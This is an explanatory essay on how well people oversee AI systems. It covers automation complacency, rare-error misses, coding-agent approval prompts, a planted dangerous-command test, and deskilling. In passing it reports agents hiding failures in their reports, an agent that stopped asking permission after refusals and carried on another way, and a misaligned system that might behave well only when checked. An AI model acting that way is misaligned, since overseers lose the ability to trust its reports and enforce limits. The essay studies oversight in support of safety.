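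The outsourcing industry in the Philippines is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That number includes information technology and other business services as well as call centres, so it is consistent with a worldwide fall in call-centre work. Employers may also be moving work there from richer countries, where Revelio found that the decline began. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI is making labour easier to trade between countries by lowering language barriers. If she is right, AI could remove jobs in one country and add them in another, and a national figure would be a poor guide to the worldwide total.

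So far, AI has not substantially reduced overall employment at American firms, but it has probably led to fewer job openings for some beginners. AI saves time on particular tasks, and at least some workers fill that time with more work.

### More output for each reviewer

For oversight, the growth in output matters more than the number of jobs. Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours a day checking work done with AI. If the number of items rises from 20 a day to 100, the time she has for each falls from 24 minutes to 4.8. Employment and working-time statistics would not change, because she still has a job and works the same hours. Her employer would need five reviewers to keep the time per item at 24 minutes.

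Ranganathan and Ye saw how such a queue can build up without anyone planning it. When product managers and designers started writing code with AI, engineers had to review and correct it, coach its writers and finish their incomplete work. Much of this reached the engineers through chat messages and quick visits to their desks, on top of their existing work. The extra code gave engineers more to check, but the researchers did not time the reviews, so they cannot say whether each piece of code got less attention.

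The reviewer can divide her time unevenly around the average of 4.8 minutes per item. If she can safely pass 90 of the 100 items after one minute each, she has 39 minutes for each of the other ten, which is more than she had at the start. This depends on choosing the right ten, because a harmful item among the 90 gets only one minute.

If the number of items grew fivefold and the miss rate tripled, fifteen times as many harmful items would get through. Better AI could offset this by making a smaller share of items harmful, but that share would have to fall to less than a fifteenth of its original level for fewer harmful items to get through than before.

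The history of paid work gives little reassurance that people will keep watching over AI, because we know much more about how many people had jobs than about what they were watching. Bank tellers kept their jobs by moving to sales and customer service, where they did not check what the cash machines did. Young women who would once have become telephone operators found work as clerks, and the automatic switches ran without them. Weavers are a closer parallel because they kept minding the machines. But each weaver came to look after several looms, so the attention available for each loom fell even as the occupation grew.

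Reorganised work can include more supervision if somebody pays for it. An employer who gains from extra output has a clear reason to produce it, but the harm from a missed error may fall on customers or appear years later. The rebound condition can also hold because people are selling, designing or writing more prompts, while the hours spent on review do not change. Hiring fewer beginners could also leave fewer experienced reviewers later.

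This arithmetic gives only how much time a reviewer has for each item. Whether she uses her 24 minutes or approves the item after one depends partly on how often she expects to find something wrong.

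## Why do people check reliable machines less?

People are bad at checking for mistakes they almost never find, even when they try hard. The psychologist Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about operators of automated industrial plants. She observed that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

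Even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer decides faster than an operator and weighs more factors, the operator also can't verify its decisions as it runs, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

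An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been watching must act without that knowledge, often with rusty skills. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

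Some operators do the opposite. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which the automation was far better than its users. The users felt they were contributing too little and intervened more often than they needed to.

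### What happens to attention

Later research has separated several causes of poor monitoring, including competition from other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected was constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the system was.

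Some people in this experiment had a system that was consistently poor, and its predictability seems to have made them less attentive. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that reliability reduces checking than it may seem. But reliability also matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites a study in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

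*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. A programmer who reviews an agent's work while finishing her own is dividing her attention in the same way as the people who monitored automation poorly in those experiments.

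Attention also declines with time on task. The half-hour limit on attention comes from experiments in which people waited for brief, infrequent signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image, by contrast, stays on the screen until she moves on. Someone who watches an agent act in real time is in a similar position to the people in those experiments, while someone who reads its finished report is closer to the radiologist.

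Radiologists still miss things, partly because what they look for is so rare. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more across many tasks.

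Caruso and colleagues explain the effect with signal detection theory, in which a searcher can miss a target either because she can't tell it from its surroundings (low sensitivity) or because she demands too much evidence before reporting it (a strict criterion). An earlier meta-analysis found that when targets are rare, searchers adopt a stricter criterion, but their sensitivity stays much the same. They may also give up sooner. By this account, a reviewer who rarely sees faults can still tell good code from bad, but she needs a more obvious fault before she objects.

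Feedback strengthens the shift, because searchers who keep hearing that "nothing there" was correct come to expect nothing. In several studies without feedback, the shift shrank or disappeared. People who review AI output often never learn what they missed, but rarity may still make them miss more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without feedback in which people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Each of the 60 participants searched 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering explained most of the effect of rarity in most of their analyses. The researchers did not control when people's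 minds wandered, so something else, such as fatigue, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

It is less clear that reliable automation makes people's minds wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes an experiment that varied the automation's reliability and found no such link, but with only 16 participants it could easily have missed one.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although these are extremes and some of the targets were probably hard to see however often they appeared. It also describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they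 also produced more false alarms.

People also tend to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves, which is called automation bias. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag and followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though they had accurate instruments. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

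Some of this reduced checking may be ordinary deference to advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays about 40% worse after inaccurate advice than after accurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

Finally, a person who has been out of the loop may notice that something is wrong but not understand it in time. According to slides from a talk hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, because the operator has lost track of the situation. This gets worse if operators trust the system so much that they stop believing it can fail. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people working with systems that fail once in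 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

The evidence on trust is mixed, however. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people with more trust in automation monitored it less effectively. But a 2021 study failed to reproduce the results of a well-known 1996 experiment on trust and human intervention in a simulated pasteurising plant, according to the replication database behind FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*.

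### When checking less makes sense

Missed failures alone don't prove that somebody checked too little, because constant checking would also be wasteful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that definitions of complacency generally require monitoring to fall below some standard of how much is appropriate. One simple standard is that a check is worth doing when

error rate × catch rate × loss from an error > cost of the check

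Suppose an error costs $1,000, a check catches half of all errors and each check costs $1. At an error rate of 0.2%, a check saves as much on average as it costs, since 0.2% × 50% × $1,000 = $1. A reviewer who checks only when the expected saving exceeds the cost therefore checks everything above that rate and nothing below it.

| Machine's error rate | Does she check? | Errors let through, as a share of all items |
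|---|---|---|
| 0.40% | Yes | 0.20% |
| 0.21% | Yes | 0.105% |
| 0.19% | No | 0.19% |
| 0.10% | No | 0.10% |
| 0.05% | No | 0.05% |

When the machine's error rate falls below 0.2%, the person checking its work stops, and the rate of uncaught errors jumps from 0.1% to 0.2% even though the machine has improved. Further improvement lowers that rate again, and once the machine's error rate is below 0.1%, fewer errors get through than at any time when she was checking.

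At the threshold, the reviewer herself is no worse off if she stops checking. Her expected loss is 2 without the check, and it is also 2 with it, because the check itself takes 1 and the errors she misses take another 1. The increase in errors let through when she stops is larger if her checks are better. With a catch rate of 90%, she would stop once the error rate fell to about 0.11%, and errors let through would rise tenfold.

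The reasoning also assumes that whoever decides on the checks bears the loss. If customers bear 900 of the 1,000 and the firm counts only its own 100, the firm will stop checking once the error rate falls to 2%. That is ten times the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile for the firm and its customers combined.

People do seem to respond to what they gain by checking and what they give up to do it. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do, and so gave up least by watching. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. A purely rational searcher would weigh both, so this result only partly fits the rule.

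*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests the question more directly by calculating how often a person in a flight simulation should look at the automated task. Unlike the simple rule above, the model's best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Judged by this model, people in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation used their attention less efficiently than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain by complacency alone.

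The psychological and economic explanations can also reinforce each other. If errors become so rare that the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 25%, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile doubles to 0.4%. She then has a sound reason to stop checking, but only because the rarity of errors has made her worse at catching them.

### Do safeguards make people careless?

The same reasoning predicts risk compensation, since a safeguard that makes carelessness less dangerous gives people a reason to be less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in 1975, about American rules requiring safety equipment in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman argued that drivers would have bought some of it without the rules, and that riskier driving offset virtually all of the remaining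 benefit. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died, although his comparison of states did not show the same pattern.

Later evidence on seat belts suggests a much smaller response. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use across American states and reported in 2003 that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. Evans's estimates of f for compulsory belts were also close to zero, whereas Peltzman's claim implies a value near −1. Compensation can still be large for some equipment, as it was for total crashes among the Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes.

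People usually compensate only partly because they want safety as well as speed. A better-protected driver can choose a quicker journey or a lower chance of injury, and will often choose some of each. Driving faster still brings fines and higher fuel bills, and a seat belt doesn't prevent crashes.

A reviewer can compensate more sharply than a driver because she can drop a check entirely. In the example above, an improvement from 0.21% to 0.19% gives an f of about −9.5, so the better machine does net harm. If the error rate instead falls from 0.40% to 0.05%, f is only about −0.14 and most of the benefit remains. Across many reviewers who stop checking at different points, the sudden jump would become a more gradual rise. A forecaster therefore needs to know how large an improvement is and how close people are to giving up their checks, which a single compensation figure taken from cars would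 not show.

### Why a good record can mislead

To use the rule, a reviewer needs the machine's error rate, which she will usually estimate from its past record. This works for frequent, ordinary mistakes but less well for misalignment, where the failures that matter may be rare and very harmful.

A run of checks that finds no errors limits how high the error rate can plausibly be. If each check catches half of all errors, then with 95% confidence the error rate is below roughly 6 divided by the number of checks. The reviewer needs about 3,000 clean checks to conclude that the rate is below 0.2%. If an error would cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below two in a million, and she would need about 3 million clean checks to justify stopping. Few people would do that many, so in practice they stop because they assume the error rate is low enough.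 Once they stop, they collect no more evidence and may not notice if an update makes the system worse.

The rule also treats each item separately, but failures may be correlated. Thousands of copies of one model can share a flaw and all fail in the same situation. A check is then worth more than the rule implies, because catching one failure could let developers prevent the rest.

The overseer may also miss the same things as the model. Shin gave four models, which newer ones have since replaced, 64 written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models mentioned the second finding in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but almost every time when asked for all significant findings. People behave similarly. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture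 of a gorilla in the scan. A doctor who trusts the model's narrow answer may have no reason to look for what it left out.

Concealed faults most directly undermine a machine's track record as evidence of its reliability. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on AI agents whose reports hid failures, and on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions. A misaligned system might also behave well whenever it expected someone to check, which would make its record under supervision poor evidence of how it behaves unsupervised.

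The rule correctly implies that a check with almost no chance of catching such behaviour is not worth doing. Reading another thousand plausible reports would not help. Gaube and colleagues similarly list being able to detect errors as one condition for effective oversight. A different kind of check may work better. In a test of 24 cases, Shin had a separate model look for anything important that the first had left out, and it found every omitted finding. Those omissions came from narrow instructions, though, and a system that was deliberately hiding something could be harder to expose.

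## How do people supervise AI agents in practice?

Records of millions of sessions, several surveys and one large test now show how people supervise AI agents. Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes one called Claude Code.

### How an agent asks for permission

In manual mode, Claude Code stops and shows the user a prompt before it runs most commands. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can approve only that command, or also approve all later commands of the same kind in that project. If she refuses, the agent stops unless she gives a reason, in which case it takes the reason into account and carries on. She can also interrupt the agent while it is working.

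Two other settings remove most of the prompts. In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Bypass mode turns the prompts off, but Anthropic says that any rules the user has written to forbid particular actions still apply.

An approval prompt helps only if the user can tell from it what the agent will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show just the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let actions through automatically,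 and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often review prevents harm.

Refusing an agent's request does not always ensure that it stays within the user's limits either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that after he refused several of a coding agent's requests, it stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had meant to set.

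### More autonomy and more interruptions

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them had full automatic approval on in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

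Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A less favourable interpretation is that experienced users have replaced a check before each action with one that may come too late.

Users' reasons for interrupting give some support to the second reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, also found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only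 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done properly, so a rise from 5% to 9% doesn't mean that users catch more dangerous actions.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate by taking more care in other ways, but found none. These developers approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards. This is evidence against a general shift to a better strategy, although the survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time.

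The trend in Anthropic's data may not be entirely due to people changing their behaviour. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, differences between people explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave AI, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing or planning, explained only 2%. Anthropic mentions two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings at the time started everybody with manual approval.

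Less intervention can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Neither reading is likely to be right for every kind of action. Interrupting an agent can work as well as approving its actions when mistakes are reversible, but can work much worse when they are not. A user who notices a bad file edit ten minutes later can restore the old version, and will have avoided many approval prompts. Ten minutes is too late if the agent has deleted a production database. Comparing the two methods properly would require measuring what share of mistakes each one catches, but the February study counts interruptions without recording what they prevented.

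### Which requests people read

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 study. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and a user who read every one might approve nearly as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. We would expect more rejections here, because a plan is written in ordinary language and is a natural place to ask for changes. Still, the gap suggests that people continue to push back when they can judge what the agent shows them.

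Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

People's own accounts of their habits are somewhat more reassuring. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions for Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But deadlines can override such habits. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything".

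Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not always check its actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code is a poor substitute for checking the actions, because a command can expose a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

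Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful about approving agents' actions either. Of those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their knowledge of problems and their approvals. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general, but they are a reason not to assume that people will supervise agents more closely when more is at stake.

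### The planted command

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

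Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of the breakdown follows:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Stopping every command that either the tester or the check rejected would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed. Six cases are few, but they suggest that people help least where the check fails. A forecaster who assumed that the two fail independently would expect about 100 commands to get past both, and the actual number was 110.

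With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that the testers behaved as developers do at work. They had little reason to read the prompts, because they were not working on their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. On balance, developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the test cannot show how much more.

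The decline within a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty prompts, also needs caution. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when that command appeared, and the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the quickest to click from the beginning. Part of the decline could therefore reflect differences between testers rather than fading attention.

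A smaller experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven were for actions nobody had asked for, which made this an easier test than finding one bad command among dozens. The seven actions were mostly minor, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have approved them because they liked the idea. The two experiments measure different things, and neither figure would be a safe default for the catch rate of human approval in general.

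Yan's experiment also tested whether people protect themselves better when they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Some of the rule-setters joined later, outside the random assignment, so the groups may have differed.

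Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result of its own test, because it makes the automated check, which looks better when people do badly. It commissioned the study and published the figures in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. The company reports that business customers using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, which helps to sell the product.

Other evidence makes the figure for the automated check fairly credible. Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in an earlier test where an agent had overstepped. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety firm Apollo Research. These results also come through Anthropic, but the catch rates, 83% and 93%, are roughly similar to the original figure. The human figure has no equally close second measurement. Anthropic itself wrote that for someone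 who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

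From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set another default. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. New users no longer begin by approving each action, so the February figures are already outdated as a forecast of their behaviour. The agent still asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People will see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them should be worth refusing. Research on rare targets suggests that people may then catch more of the dangerous ones, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

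### The shortcuts developers take

Developers who no longer read every action an agent takes still have to decide whether to trust the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned with them and reviewed their output, but rarely watched them work.

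Dhanorkar's interview findings fit poorly with Anthropic's description of experienced users who actively monitor their agents, and with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57% said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed. The difference may arise because Dhanorkar's interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 interviewees also worked at Microsoft, like the researchers.

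The interviewees relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the results. Many judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others used tests instead of reading the code, since a failed test is easier to spot than a faulty line. Some skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. Several trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit".

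Each shortcut replaces something hard to check with something easier, so it works only if problems in the harder thing always show up in the easier one. Tests that a person has written carefully may come close to this. Tests written by the agent offer much less protection, because the agent can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. One developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agents with similar training may also make the same mistake. Reviewing the agent's plan is the weakest of these shortcuts for catching anything the agent did that was not in the plan.

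Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits necessary adaptations, "not lazy shortcuts", because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The developers were selective about when to use them. One read and approved every line for software that other systems depended on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code agents write. These habits may well be the best use of a developer's time, but they may still miss more errors than careful review would.

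### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They note that a user wants the agent to finish her task but is also supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. The agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than she can read them. Repeated requests for approval tire her, so she approves more quickly, and as she follows less of the work she becomes less able to judge the next request. Passi is an author of both this paper and the interview study, so the two are not fully independent.

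They put much of the blame on design, arguing that developers build agents to display their own processing, but an overseer needs to know which decisions deserve her attention and what each would lead to. Some of the survey evidence supports this. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding code they had not written.

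The damage could also spread to later systems through the training loop described earlier, in which agents learn from tired users' approvals to be easy to approve. Many developers already train their models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users reject their actions. They could cause this problem without intending to, simply by treating approval as success when the real goal is a correct action that somebody has examined properly.

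The planted-command test shows that an approval can be weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose reviewers approve every safe command and 86% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. An approval then raises the odds that a command is safe by only about 16%. If reviewers caught 90% of the dangerous commands, an approval would raise those odds tenfold. Salerno and colleagues warn of a similar problem with tools that learn what to allow from a user's past decisions, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference.

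Researchers have observed parts of this loop, such as people preferring agreeable models and agents hiding failures, but they have not shown the whole loop in a deployed agent. The loop's strength depends on how much developers rely on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies are moving towards training on feedback from AI models, which they think further weakens human feedback as a corrective. This move would also weaken the loop, since fewer approvals from tired users would reach the training data. Developers could also use signals that depend less on users' attention, such as whether a user later undoes a change.

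Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. In one reply, they cite research in which training models to reason better also made them generate more false information about the tools they use. Better systems may therefore bring new errors for people to learn to spot. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out helpful adaptation. Experienced users do change how they supervise agents, and the evidence so far doesn't show that the change is always for the worse.

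Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports this. About 58% of respondents wanted lasting records of what an agent had done, but 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The form of the information may matter more than the amount. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of code before and after a change were less likely to approve several types of risky action, although these developers may simply have been more careful.

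The last objection is that well-aligned systems will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' preferences won't reliably produce them if users stop examining what they approve. This is a good reason to keep supervising today's agents, but it applies less to future systems trained in other ways.

Their case is strongest for attention, which can fade within an hour and return after a break. They also claim that working with agents gradually erodes the knowledge a person needs to recognise a mistake. Approval records cannot test that claim, because they show what people clicked, not which mistakes people could have recognised.

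## Does relying on AI erode skill and create dependence?

Researchers have to take the AI away to test whether people could still recognise a mistake on their own. Such tests show that people often learn less when AI does a new task for them. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have is weaker. But an organisation can become dependent on AI even if all its staff keep their skills.

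### Lost, missing and unused skills

People who do badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but not be using it. A warning may be enough to get people to use a skill they still have, but not to restore one they lost or teach one they never learned. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses the term "never-skilling" for what may happen to clinicians who rely on AI before mastering the basics.

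The best way to tell these cases apart is to measure people's unaided performance before they start using AI and several times afterwards, and to compare the results with those of a similar group who don't use it. Without that control group, a change in performance could reflect experience, tiredness or harder work. A final test in which people have a strong reason to try can show whether they have lost a skill or just stopped using it.

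| Compared with the control group, AI users are... | Before using AI | Later, without AI | Without AI, when trying hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | As good | Worse | Still worse |
| Skill never acquired | Equally unskilled | Worse, because the control group has learned | Still worse |
| Skill unused | As good | Worse | As good |

Hardly any study does all of this. AI companies have records of millions of sessions, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these show people using skills they already have, not forming new ones. Controlled trials can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

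### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who more often find adenomas prevent more cancers. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors worked without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate in 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error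 from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already acquired the skill.

The study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how busy the doctors were. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, which may have left doctors more tired or rushed. The later figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, so the real increase was probably larger.

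Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. But doctors in Poland who used AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to The Hospitalist, which is less than they had found without it a few months earlier. If they had searched less carefully only when the AI was off, their results with AI should have gone up. Either something else, such as workload, lowered detection on all days, or doctors were also searching less carefully with the AI on. The second explanation has some support, since an earlier experiment found that people's eyes travel less across the image when AI is marking it.

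Budzyń and his co-authors were surprised that detection rates fell more steeply in centres that had started with higher rates. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Scientific American quotes the researchers' explanation that continuous exposure can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused", which would mean they had stopped fully using a skill they still had. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter to the journal that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. That is reassuring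 but not conclusive, because these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half. Budzyń and colleagues call the study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to the letters.

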